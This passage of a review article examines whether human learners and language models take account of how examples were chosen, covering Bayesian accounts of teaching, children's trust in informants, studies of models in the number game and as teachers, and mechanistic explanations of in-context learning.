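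Other researchers have asked whether simpler processes, the simplest being resemblance, could explain the narrowing. In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalysed the data from the 12 experiments, using image-recognition models to measure how much each test picture resembled the examples. Resemblance partly predicted people's choices. However, after three examples of one narrow kind, such as three Dalmatians, people extended the word to only 1.1% of the more distant members of the class, such as other animals, compared with 77.5% after three examples from across the class. No single cut-off for resemblance reproduced this change.

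*Word learning as category formation* (Caplan, 2025) describes a model that forms categories step by step, without comparing a full set of hypotheses, and reports that it matches human behaviour in seven versions of the task. The Bayesian account has made at least one wrong prediction. It implies that children who know more about a category should interpret several similar examples more narrowly, but Jenkins and colleagues (2015) found that these children interpreted them more broadly.

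These alternatives address the number and variety of examples. To explain why a teacher's examples have a different effect from the learner's own, they would need another assumption, perhaps that people attend differently to objects they pick themselves.

### Adults who assume different things

The modest average effect of a teacher may partly reflect how much people differ in the mixture of weak and strong sampling they assume. Navarro and colleagues found that this mixture also shifts with the pattern of the examples. To show why a mixture can be sensible, they describe someone learning how strong beer is, whose first four beers have alcohol contents of 4.6%, 4.6%, 4.6% and 4.5%. If this person treated the four as random draws from all beers, they would conclude that every beer very likely falls between 4% and 5%.

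But two of the four beers were the same brand, and all four were Australian beers that are often sold in similar places. They carry about as much information as one or two independent examples, and someone who allows for this will be less surprised by a Belgian beer at 8.5%. Similarly, a learner who suspects that a teacher's second and third examples are near copies of the first should not narrow the rule as much as the size principle suggests. Two people can therefore see the same examples, agree about where they came from, and still reasonably generalise to different degrees.

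### Do eye contact and a child's name mark a lesson?

The developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely proposed that adults use *ostensive signals* to show children that they are being taught. These signals include making eye contact, saying the child's name, using the tone of voice people use with small children, and looking back and forth between the child and an object. In Shafto and colleagues' summary of this thesis, called *natural pedagogy*, the signals lead young children to assume that the adult has chosen what follows to support broad generalisations. The thesis also holds that the signals engage special learning mechanisms. Bonawitz and colleagues cite several experiments in which children learned more from a demonstration, and applied what they learned more widely, in teaching situations than in others.

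The "broad generalisations" are compatible with the taught preschoolers' narrow exploration, because a child can conclude from one lesson both that all toys of this kind squeak and that squeaking is all they do.

The main rival explanation is that the signals just attract attention. A child who hears their name looks up, sees more of the demonstration and remembers it better, without assuming anything about why the adult is giving it. Children also have many chances to notice that something useful tends to follow eye contact and their own name, so their response to these signals may be ordinary learning. Behaviour often fits both social and non-social explanations, as Lewis and Frank observed in their earlier paper. Children who hear an unfamiliar word, for example, tend to pick the object whose name they don't know. They may be reasoning that the speaker would have used the familiar name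 for the familiar object, or they may just assume that each kind of thing has one name.

The toy experiments show that ostensive signals alone do not determine how much preschoolers explore. Children in the interrupted condition received the same signals as the taught children but explored more. Children who overheard another child's lesson explored little, although the experimenter addressed none of the signals to them. When she gave the same signals to a parent, the watching child explored freely. Extra attention to the squeaker could explain why some children spent longer on it, but it less easily explains why a child would conclude that the other tubes do nothing.

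These results do not refute natural pedagogy, and Bonawitz and colleagues do not claim that they do. The thesis is about infants, and four-year-olds may have learned to recognise lessons in other ways. The children who overheard a lesson also saw the experimenter direct signals at someone, which may have helped them recognise it as teaching. The experimenter combined these signals with the words "I'm going to show you how my toy works", so the experiments do not isolate the effect of eye contact or tone of voice.

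In the squeaky-ball experiment, the adult said "Look!" and squeezed the ball in the same way each time she reached into the box. Infants extended the squeak to a yellow ball after she had squeezed one blue ball, but mostly did not after she had squeezed three. This is some evidence that the sample affects how far infants generalise, but it does not show whether the signals also matter, because the adult gave them in both cases. Testing this would require a cue that holds infants' attention equally well without suggesting a lesson, and a measure of what infants conclude as well as how long they look.

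### Teachers who leave things out

A learner who draws conclusions from what a teacher leaves out needs to notice when the teacher is unreliable. In 2014, Gweon, Pelton, Konopka and Schulz studied what they called "sins of omission", where everything a teacher shows is true but something the learner needed is missing. According to Bass, Hawthorne-Madell and colleagues, in *Not by number alone*, children aged six and seven rated a teacher who showed one function of a toy as less helpful when the toy had several functions than when it had only one. Children of this age also explored a new toy more broadly if its teacher had left something out before. In a later study, even four-year-olds preferred the fully informative teacher when they had to choose between two.

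Teachers may leave things out because they don't know about them, and a learner who judges teachers fairly would allow for this. Bass and colleagues modelled such a learner as inferring α, the teacher's selectivity. A high α indicates a careful teacher.

Suppose a careful teacher shows each function they know with probability 0.9, and a careless one with probability 0.5. If a teacher knows one function and shows it, the odds are 1.8 to 1 that the teacher is careful. If a teacher knows four functions but gives the same demonstration of only one, the probability of that choice is 0.9 × 0.1³, or 0.0009, for a careful teacher and 0.5⁴, or 0.0625, for a careless one. The odds are then about 69 to 1 that the teacher is careless.

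Bass and colleagues tested the model on 1,024 adults with a cartoon about a gadget with four buttons. Two buttons were useful because they gave the time and the weather, and the other two just made the gadget beep or say hello. One character discovered some or all of the functions and then taught some or all of those to another. People gave higher ratings to teachers who taught more functions and more useful ones. They gave lower ratings to teachers who had known more, so a teacher who taught two functions was rated higher if those were the only two they knew. The usefulness of the two affected the rating only if the teacher had held something back. Across the 15 versions of the story, the model accounted for 96% of the variation in average ratings.

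People did not fully excuse teachers' ignorance at first. They rated teachers who taught two functions higher than those who taught one, even when both had taught everything they knew. They rated each teacher twice, before and after answering questions that drew attention to the teacher's knowledge and intentions. For teachers who had known only one function and taught it, the second rating was 0.77 points higher on a seven-point scale. The participants were onlookers who could see all four functions. A learner usually can't see what a teacher has omitted, and has to discover it later or hear about it from someone else.

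### Which informants children believe

*Vigilance* means adjusting how much one learns from a source to the source's knowledge and motives, and children show some of it well before school age. *24-Month-Olds' Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon* lists many experiments in which preschoolers avoided learning a new word from someone who seemed ignorant or unsure of an object's name, had named other objects wrongly, disagreed with the majority, or was a novice or a stranger. Preschoolers may still remember parts of what such a person said if they have reason to think it could matter in the situation.

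Most of these cues concern what the informant knows, as do the differences between the toy conditions, where the adult knew how the toy worked and finished the lesson, had to stop early, or had only just found the toy. There is less evidence about motives. Bass and colleagues note that both children and adults excuse people who cause harm out of ignorance, but their cartoons varied only what the teacher knew, so people had to infer why a knowledgeable teacher had kept quiet.

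If a teacher doesn't know whether the blue tube lights up, their silence about it gives no information, and the child might as well try it. If the teacher knows and is hiding it, the silence may be a reason to try that tube first, and the child should also ask why the teacher chose to show the squeaker. The standard model of teaching excludes deliberate hiding because it assumes that the teacher wants to help, but formal models of self-interested sources cover it.

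## Do language models take account of how examples were chosen?

People can draw different conclusions from the same examples depending on who chose them and why. Researchers have mostly studied an easier question about language models, which is whether a model moves towards the narrowest fitting rule as examples accumulate. By the size principle, it should if the examples are drawn at random from the cases that fit the rule. Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and in three smaller models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. All five came out in 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

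### The number game and the city game

Bigelow and Piantadosi had already collected human answers for the number game, from 606 people who saw one to four numbers at a time, so models could be compared with people. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the 146 sets of numbers that fit at least two of their 33 candidate rules. They also built a city game, with 181 sets of one to four cities and 18 candidate rules. For example, Frankfurt and Marseille are both in Europe, in the northern hemisphere and in developed countries. "In Europe" is the narrowest of these rules, and a model that accepts Paris and Barcelona but rejects Tokyo and New York is following it. Nobody has collected human answers for the city game, so models are compared mainly with a Bayesian model that uses the size principle.

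The simplest prompt said that a computer program had produced certain values and asked whether it would also produce another value. People favoured the narrowest rule much more as the number of examples grew. The models mostly did not, and their answers usually matched the narrowest rule no better than random answers or a constant "yes" would. In the number game, Llama-3-8B answered yes to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people. Only GPT-4o improved slightly with three or four examples.

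Models that scored higher on factual questions about numbers and cities were no more likely to favour the narrowest rule. Padmanabhan and colleagues tested the models with direct questions, such as whether 2 is even or whether Kinshasa is a capital. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.98 for numbers and Mistral-7B only 0.38, while all five models scored at least 0.81 for cities.

Two other prompts drew attention to the candidate rules. One included two worked answers that named a rule before applying it. This is a form of *chain-of-thought* prompting, which encourages a model to write out its reasoning. The other listed the properties of every example and of the number in question, such as "64 is even, a perfect square, a perfect cube". The list brought GPT-4o close to human behaviour in the number game, and the worked answers had a similar effect. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B improved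 substantially on cities when given the list, but less on numbers, and Gemma-2-9B showed no clear pattern.

GPT-4o could favour narrow rules over broad ones when the prompt listed the candidate rules, but it seldom did so without the list, whereas people did. In a related effect, people find "all animals have this property" less convincing after hearing that polar bears, brown bears and grizzly bears have it than after hearing about brown bears alone, because three kinds of bear suggest that the property is specific to bears. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues (2024) in which language models struggled to reproduce this effect when given only the task instructions.

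None of this tests whether a model believes that a teacher chose the examples. The prompts mention a computer program that produces values, which suggests random draws from the values that fit. Because this description never changed, the results can't show whether GPT-4o would have answered differently if the same numbers had come from somewhere else. Its best results show only that its answers can fit the examples and become more precise as more arrive.

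### Too broad and too narrow

In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found the opposite error in o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. They gave it all 255 of Bigelow and Piantadosi's sets and asked about every number from 1 to 100, ten times each. After a single example, such as 15, o1-mini rarely accepted any other number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and multiples of 5. After four examples, o1-mini's answers matched those of a Bayesian model about as closely as people's answers did.

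To find the source of the difference, Bazigaran and Sohn removed parts of the Bayesian model and measured how far each version's answers were from the actual answers. A distance of 0 means identical answers, and 1 is the maximum.

| Version of the Bayesian model | Distance from people | Distance from o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Uses only the most probable rule | 0.60 | 0.50 |
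| No priors, uses only the rule with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last version, which always picks the narrowest candidate, fits o1-mini best. The candidates include every interval between 1 and 100, even those containing a single number, so given the example 15, this version predicts that the program accepts only 15. In Tenenbaum's experiment, a model that always chose the narrowest rule fit people's judgments worst because it also did not generalize beyond a single example.

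In the human column, people's answers fit slightly better without the size principle, which is some evidence against the theory. The full model improves to 0.30 when its balance between rules and intervals is tuned to people's answers, but Bazigaran and Sohn report no such tuning for the reduced versions, so that comparison is uneven. The better fit without the size principle would also be expected if many of these people assumed a mixture of weak and strong sampling, as Navarro and colleagues found in simpler problems.

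o1-mini's narrow answers do not show that it was thinking about how the numbers were selected. A system with a fixed preference for repeating what it has seen would give the same answers, and neither Bazigaran and Sohn nor Padmanabhan and colleagues varied the account of where the numbers came from.

### A lesson with the wrong rule

*Learning Mental Models From Unreliable Evidence* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with children on a task that begins with a misleading lesson. A hundred children aged seven to ten watched a video in which a teacher said that each box opens with the key of the same colour, and opened a red box with a red key. The true rule was that the number on the key had to match the number of shapes on the box, and the red key worked only because it also had the right number. The children then had five minutes to open five boxes with 13 keys, and even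 the right key sometimes failed. Two thirds opened every box, but only 15% then applied the true rule to new boxes.

The researchers built agents in which a language model wrote candidate rules as short programs, and a separate procedure used them to choose which key to try. Agents built on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 could discover the true rule, while those built on DeepSeek V3.2 did not, even with a full description of the boxes. When the keys became unreliable, the agents' choices moved towards those of a model that sometimes attributes a failure to the key instead of rejecting the rule. The same model described the children best. The agents examined the boxes more systematically than the children. They always started by trying keys and switched to inspecting boxes after a few failures, whereas 30 children never inspected a box and 22 began by inspecting one.

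The agents also always started with the colour rule, but 21 of the children tried something else first. Qin and colleagues had put the colour rule into the agents' prompt as a starting hypothesis, so the agents may have been following the prompt rather than trusting the teacher more than the children did. A test of trust would show agents the same demonstration but describe it differently, for example by saying that the person in the video had never seen the boxes before. Qin and colleagues did not run such a condition with either group.

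### Better examples help any learner

Well-chosen examples fit fewer wrong rules, so they help even a literal learner, which only checks whether a rule fits the examples. A model that learns more from them than from poor examples therefore hasn't necessarily recognised the teacher's intent. *Showing versus Doing* gives a simple case. Someone drawing even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, is as likely to get 2, 2 and 2 as 2, 18 and 202. The second set is much better for teaching because it rules out "the number 2", which a naive learner could infer from the first.

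Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, point out that the choice of examples in a prompt affects whether the rule is ambiguous. Suppose a prompt pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the USA. The rule could be "capital" or "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. If the prompt instead pairs Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only "largest city" fits of the two.

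In one experiment, models had to name a sport associated with a country. Some demonstrations used a distinctive national or traditional sport, which strongly suggested one rule. Others used a sport that several rules could explain. Qwen3-30B answered 16% of test questions correctly after eight ambiguous demonstrations, compared with 56% after eight that identified the rule. For the larger Qwen3-235B, the figures were 20% and 60%.

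These are large gains, but the theory that Tong and colleagues use to explain them treats the demonstrations as independent draws and includes no teacher. A problem like the one about cities also could not show whether a learner is pedagogic. Japan and France are poor examples for teaching either "capital" or "largest city", because in each country the capital is also the largest city. A teacher of either rule would do better to show Australia, with Canberra for "capital" or Sydney for "largest city". Since Japan and France are equally poor choices under both rules, a literal learner and a pedagogic learner would both remain undecided if they started with equal priors on the two rules.

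An older experiment gave GPT-3 examples that had been optimised for a different learner. In *Think Big, Teach Small* (2021), Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues taught GPT-3 operations on strings of zeros and ones. Each operation could be written as a program in a tiny programming language. For each one, they computed the smallest set of examples that would teach it to a learner that always picks the shortest program consistent with the examples.

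For the operation "print the first character", the smallest set was a single example, with input 0 and output 0. That is enough for the imagined learner because "print the first character" takes one instruction, while "copy the whole string" needs a loop. Most people would probably guess "copy". A pedagogic learner who knew how the teacher chose examples could still get it right, by reasoning that a teacher of "copy" would have shown a longer string. GPT-3's prompt did not mention a teacher, so there was no particular reason for the model to make this inference.

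Across 300 operations, the largest version of GPT-3 answered 18% of the test questions correctly after the minimal sets, 31% after two more examples and 43% after five more. The teacher had planned for a learner with different priors, which the extra examples partly made up for, so the low first figure doesn't show that GPT-3 failed to recognise teaching. In a smaller comparison on eight operations, the largest GPT-3 did better on average than 30 human volunteers at every stage.

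Human teachers can misjudge a machine learner too. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?* (2026), Hocquette, Langer and colleagues asked 39 people to teach a computer six operations on lists, such as finding the largest element or checking whether a list is in ascending order. Each person could write up to ten examples per operation. The researchers gave the examples to five systems that infer programs, one of them a language model, and counted only the best result for each set of examples. An expert who knew how the systems worked wrote examples that led to perfect accuracy on all six operations. The participants' examples often led to lower accuracy, and in several comparisons they did worse than random lists.

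One participant taught "sorted" with four examples: 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 were sorted, and 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 were not. A system learned that a list is sorted if its second element is at least as large as its first. This rule fits all four examples, but few people would think the participant meant it. Another participant taught "last element" with two four-element lists, and a system learned "fourth element".

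A learner that expected human teachers to use short, tidy lists might avoid these errors. It could recognise that the lists all had four elements because short lists are easy to write, not because the number four mattered. But a learner that found "last element" more plausible than "fourth element" would also get it right without considering the teacher. Hocquette and colleagues tested only one language model, the fairly small DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and report the best of the five systems rather than how each one did. Their results are therefore informative about human teachers but provide little evidence about how language models interpret them.

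### Language models as teachers

Choosing examples for someone else requires some idea of what that person will learn from them. *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (Harootonian, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a teaching task previously given to people. A student moves down a network of connected circles and collects the points in each circle they reach. The student knows only some of the connections and takes the best route they know. The teacher sees the whole network and the student's route, and can reveal one connection.

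In one example from the instructions, a student earned 4 points and finished in a circle worth 1 point, although the circle before it also led to one worth 3. The student would have used that connection if they had known about it, so the teacher should reveal it, which raises the student's score to 6. A teacher who doesn't think about the student could use a rule of thumb, such as revealing whichever connection joins the two most valuable circles. This often works, but it teaches nothing if the student already knows the connection.

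The researchers compared each model's choices with several possible strategies. Most models' choices best matched those of a Bayes-optimal teacher, which works out what the student probably doesn't know and reveals the connection that should help most. Most models also scored close to this ideal. People were more divided. One group reasoned about the student, while a weaker group relied on rules of thumb. A few models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a similar mixture.

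Harootonian and colleagues warn that a good fit does not prove that a model infers what the student knows, because the model could have learned a sophisticated shortcut that maps routes and points to good advice. Marking three connections that the student probably didn't know had improved people's later teaching. Some models did the same exercise before teaching and marked sensible connections, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse, which gives some further reason for caution.

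In *Toward In-Context Teaching*, Ross and Andreas (2024) tested GPT-4 as a teacher of students with misconceptions. One simulated student multiplied fractions as if adding them, and so needed examples of multiplication. GPT-4 chose better examples than random selection but did worse than ATOM, a Bayesian teacher that inferred each student's misconception from their answers.

When the students were people trying to work out a mystery function, GPT-4 and ATOM taught about equally well, and both did better than random selection of examples. The experimenters had misled each student about one of two parts of the function. ATOM correctly identified which part 71% of the time and GPT-4 only 53%, where guessing would give 50%. Much of GPT-4's success must therefore have come from something other than diagnosing the student. Ross and Andreas noticed that it tended to start with small numbers, which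 may be easier for people to learn from.

### Does a good teacher recognise teaching?

Shafto and colleagues model a pedagogic learner as reasoning about a teacher, who in turn reasons about a literal learner. A system that can predict what a literal learner will conclude, and choose examples accordingly, already has most of what it needs to learn as a pedagogic learner. It would also have to infer the teacher's intended rule from the example, and recognise when to do so.

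There is reason to doubt that the second ability follows automatically from the first. People in Shafto and colleagues' games behaved more like the model's pedagogic learner if they had just been teaching. Those who had not taught first were presumably just as able to teach, but they seem to have used that ability less as learners. Similarly, GPT-4o could identify the properties of numbers almost perfectly but made little use of them in the number game until a prompt mentioned them.

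Harootonian and colleagues told the models that they were teachers, explained how the student chose a route and showed examples of good advice. A prompt with a few demonstrations usually doesn't include information about who wrote them. A model might teach very well when asked to, and still treat the demonstrations in its own prompt as a pattern to continue.

The simulated students in Ross and Andreas's study were literal learners, so they can't help with this question. Ross and Andreas list this as a limitation and suggest that future work could simulate students who reason about why a teacher chose an example. A more direct test would make one model both teacher and learner in the same problem. If the model avoids an example when it teaches a rule, it should count that example as evidence against the rule when another teacher shows it. None of the studies above made this comparison.

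### The decisive experiment

A decisive experiment would give a model the same examples each time and change only the description of how they were chosen. It could reuse two familiar problems. In one, the model is given 2, 16 and 4 and has to judge whether 12 also fits the rule, which is either "powers of two" or "even numbers". In the other, the model is shown the 4 chosen from three cards numbered 4, 6 and 9, and has to judge whether the rule is "even", "square" or "multiple of six".

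Assuming equal priors and a teacher who anticipates a literal learner with α = 1, the predictions are:

| What the prompt says about the examples | Probability that 12 fits | Probability of "even" after the 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone picked them at random from all the numbers or cards, then checked that they fit | 50% | 50% |
| A machine drew them at random from those that fit | 0.3% | 50% |
| A helpful teacher chose them freely | under 0.001% | 64% |
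| A helpful teacher had nothing else to show | 50% | 50% |

The number problem has different answers under weak and strong sampling, so it tests whether the model distinguishes the two. It is not useful for detecting whether the model believes a teacher chose the examples, because the probability is already 0.3% and a further drop would be hard to see. The card problem can detect that belief, because only a teacher's free choice moves the answer away from 50%.

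The last row tests whether a model is responding to the teacher's choice or only to the word "teacher", which might change its answer because it resembles the wording of textbooks and quizzes. In this row the teacher had no other card to show, so the choice of the 4 carries no information. A model that represents the teacher's options should return to 50%, while one that reads all lessons in the same way would not.

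A second version of the card problem should reverse the right answer. If "odd" replaces "multiple of six", the 6 fits only "even", while the 9 fits both "square" and "odd". If a helpful teacher chooses the 4, "square" is now more likely, again at 64%. A model that favours "even" whenever the prompt mentions a teacher would get this version wrong.

An experiment would need about 200 independent answers per condition to detect the predicted difference between 50% and 64% about four times out of five. The answers should come from many different sets of cards and rules, since asking one question 200 times would mostly measure how a model responds to that question. Each problem should also check that the model has understood the description of how the examples were chosen.

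It would be worth running each experiment twice, once with the model answering immediately and once with it reasoning first. A capable model that reasons at length might work out explicitly what a teacher would have done. That would show that it can make the inference, but not that it does so whenever it learns a rule from a prompt. GPT-4o's results in the number game suggest that the two conditions could give very different answers.

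A limited search found no version of this experiment run on models released in 2026. The closest match, *Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026), adapted an earlier experiment on advice and spying to compare deliberate teaching with accidental exposure. It used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and measured changes in the models' confidence about a translation instead of which rule they inferred from examples.

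## Other explanations of how a model picks up a rule from its prompt

Researchers have proposed several ways a language model could adopt a rule from its prompt without accounting for who chose the examples. Some explanations describe what the model infers, and others describe which parts of the network produce the behavior, so more than one could be true.

### Inferring a hidden concept

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the explanation closest to the Bayesian theory of human learning. Models train by predicting how documents continue, and most documents have a common thread, which Xie and colleagues call a *concept*. In a short biography, for example, a nationality tends to follow a name, and an occupation tends to follow the nationality. A model that recognises early that a text is a biography will predict the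 rest better, so training favours models that infer the concept.

The same ability would help with a prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was", for which GPT-3 rated "Polish" the most probable next word. In the theory, the model's prediction is an average over concepts:

P(output | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(output | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

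The last term is the posterior from Bayes' rule. As examples accumulate, it concentrates on the concept they share. Real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to another person's name, as the prompt does. Xie and colleagues proved that a model that had learned its training text perfectly would still identify the right concept given enough examples, as long as each example carries more information about the concept than these jumps obscure.

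Their experiments used small models and artificial documents, each generated from a known concept. The models learned from examples in a prompt, and did better with more examples and longer ones. This ability depended on the training documents having concepts. The experiments show that the mechanism can work, but not that a large model trained on ordinary text uses it.

### Recognising a familiar task

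If a model already learned a task in training, the demonstrations may only need to indicate which task to do. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by giving demonstrations random labels, so that a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". Across six language models, including GPT-3, with 16 demonstrations per prompt, random labels lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text usually lowered them by 3 to 16 points, and using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly.

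*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) calls this *task recognition* and distinguishes it from *task learning*, in which a model works out a new rule from how inputs and labels are paired. Min and colleagues' result suggested that models did little task learning.

That conclusion was too strong. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured how much probability models gave to the correct label, as well as how often their top answer was right. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, switching to random labels almost always made its probabilities worse. Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues missed this because they looked only at top answers, stopped at 16 examples although the damage grows with more, included only one model with over 20 billion parameters, and used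 some tasks on which the models were close to guessing.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether models could tell which of two researchers on the team had written a private message, a task no model could have seen in training. Llama 2 models learned to do this from examples in the prompt. But when the labels contradicted what a model had learned in training, more examples improved its answers only up to a point. Examples near the end of the prompt had more influence than earlier ones.

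Recognition alone doesn't explain which task a model will follow when the demonstrations fit two familiar ones. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, gave two versions of GPT-3 sets of 16 ambiguous demonstrations. In one set, every review labelled 1 was a positive film review and every review labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could depend on either sentiment or topic. The label a model gave to a positive restaurant review would then show which rule it had adopted. Both versions strongly favoured sentiment.

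On tasks with two passages, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original version tended to use shallow features, like whether the passages shared words. The version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, text-davinci-002, tended to use the rule about meaning.

These preferences reveal the models' priors and little else, because the demonstrations would be equally poor choices for teaching either rule.

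Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards the less natural rule. Text-davinci-002 followed that rule on 30.5% of test questions on average. Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1, added 24 points. An explicit instruction also added 24, and a short explanation after each example added 34. Replacing half of the examples with ones that fit only the less natural rule added 21, so the model still followed it only about half of the time, even though eight examples contradicted the alternative. That is poor performance for any learner that infers its rule from the examples, whether or not it considers the teacher's intent.

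### Does this count as learning?

De Wynter (2025) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that the answer depends on how strictly one defines learning. Under the formal definition, a learner that has seen examples from one source must also keep its error rate low on examples from different sources. De Wynter tested whether models do this on nine tasks, such as checking whether a string contains "abcabb" or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The tasks used as little ordinary language as possible, so that models had to rely on the examples.

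The four models, which included GPT-4o, reached their best average accuracy with 50 to 100 examples. With that many examples, the wording of the instructions hardly mattered, and replacing the task description with random words gave about the same accuracy. Accuracy fell as the test questions became less like the examples, most steeply with chain-of-thought prompts. It also varied widely between formally similar tasks, with a best average of 94% for finding "abcabb" but 63% for checking routes out of a maze. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is a form of learning but not a robust one.

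All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study excluded models that reason before answering. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but to remain sensitive to unfamiliar test questions. The results also provide little evidence about pedagogic learning, because a program generated the examples at random. A learner that expects helpful examples has no advantage when nobody has selected them.

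### Copying heads and task vectors

Other researchers have looked inside models for the parts that pick up a rule from the prompt. An *attention head* is a component that brings information from earlier in the text to the point where the model is making a prediction. Some attention heads, called *induction heads*, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy whatever came after it. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text has just reached another "A", an induction head predicts "B". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) studied small models made only of attention heads and argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning.

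Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later revised that account in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact code for the task, by switching off each kind in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Switching off function-vector heads sharply reduced the models' accuracy on tasks they had to learn from ten examples. In models with over a billion parameters, switching off induction heads but leaving function-vector heads on reduced accuracy about as little as switching off random heads. They also found that many function-vector heads begin as induction heads early in training, and they speculate that learning to copy helps models develop the more abstract mechanism.

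Even in simple copying, language models don't behave as if they follow an exact rule. Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) found in *Illusion or Algorithm?* that the Pythia models could continue patterns of random words and word fragments, which they were unlikely to have memorised. But the models did worse when the fragments were rare, whereas an exact copying procedure would work equally well on any of them.

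A related experiment isolated the compact code. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave models demonstrations such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and then a dummy question, "Plum →". They recorded the model's internal numbers at the last arrow, partway through the network. They then ran the model on a new question, "Corn →", without demonstrations, and replaced its numbers at the arrow with the recorded ones. Across 18 simple tasks, models given this *task vector* kept 80–90% of their normal accuracy, compared with 10–20% with neither demonstrations nor the vector.

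The vector could override demonstrations. When Hendel and colleagues gave the model demonstrations of picking the last item in a list but inserted the vector for picking the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. According to *From Compression to Expression* (2025), as the number of demonstrations grows, vectors for the same task become more alike and vectors for different tasks move further apart. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the demonstrations and acts like one representative example.

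A task vector encodes the rule that the model inferred, so it is compatible with any account of how the model inferred it, including pedagogic learning. Researchers could look for a teacher's influence by recording the vector for the same ambiguous demonstrations under two descriptions of who chose them. If describing the chooser as a teacher moves the vector towards the rule that a teacher would have meant, the model must have used the description when it formed the vector.

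### How belief grows with the number of examples

Bayesian explanations also make numerical predictions. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model how a language model's belief in a concept grows with the number of examples, N:

log odds of the concept = b + γN^(1−α)

The *log odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means that the concept is as likely as not. The first term, b, is the log odds before any examples, and γ sets the strength of the evidence. The exponent makes later examples count for less. (This α is unrelated to the one for how selective a teacher is.) With independent examples, Bayes' rule would give α = 0, and each example would add the same amount. The researchers adopted the discount as a correction because earlier studies had found that evidence in a prompt accumulates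 more slowly than Bayes' rule predicts.

Converting log odds into probabilities produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose, for illustration, that b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5:

| Examples | Log odds | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% |

The first 16 examples seem to have little effect, and the next 48 raise the probability by 76 points. The model's behaviour appears to change suddenly, although the evidence grows smoothly throughout.

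Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from 2024. Their five main datasets each describe a personality that the model does not normally adopt: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. Each contains 1,000 questions asking whether a statement is something "you would say". The answer that fits the personality is "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the rest, so a model can't match it by always agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 answered questions, enough to show the whole S-curve.

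The researchers also used *activation steering*, adding a vector to the model's internal numbers to push it towards a concept. In the formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds. With the illustrative values above, adding 2 would lower the halfway point from 36 examples to 16.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities at steering strengths that the researchers had left out when fitting it. This does not test whether a formula fitted to short prompts can predict behaviour in longer ones. The formula describes average behaviour better than individual answers.

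Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, did test longer prompts. In their two-concept formula, each concept gives some probability to each example. Call these P⁺ for the right concept and P⁻ for the alternative, with priors ρ⁺ and ρ⁻. After n examples:

log odds of the right concept = log(ρ⁺/ρ⁻) + Kn × log(P⁺/P⁻)

K measures how efficiently the model uses an example. Here the evidence grows in proportion to n, as it would in Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0. Another difference is that the predicted probability of the next example levels off at P⁺, so a model can assign nearly all its probability to one task and still be uncertain about the answer.

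Arora and colleagues compared this law with three other curves on small models they had trained on artificial text. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law had the lowest error (0.049, against 0.062 for the next best). When they fitted the curves to all of the data, an ordinary logistic curve did slightly better than the Bayesian law (0.0268 against 0.0279). Several formulas can fit the same S-shaped curve, so a close fit is weak evidence that a model performs Bayesian inference.

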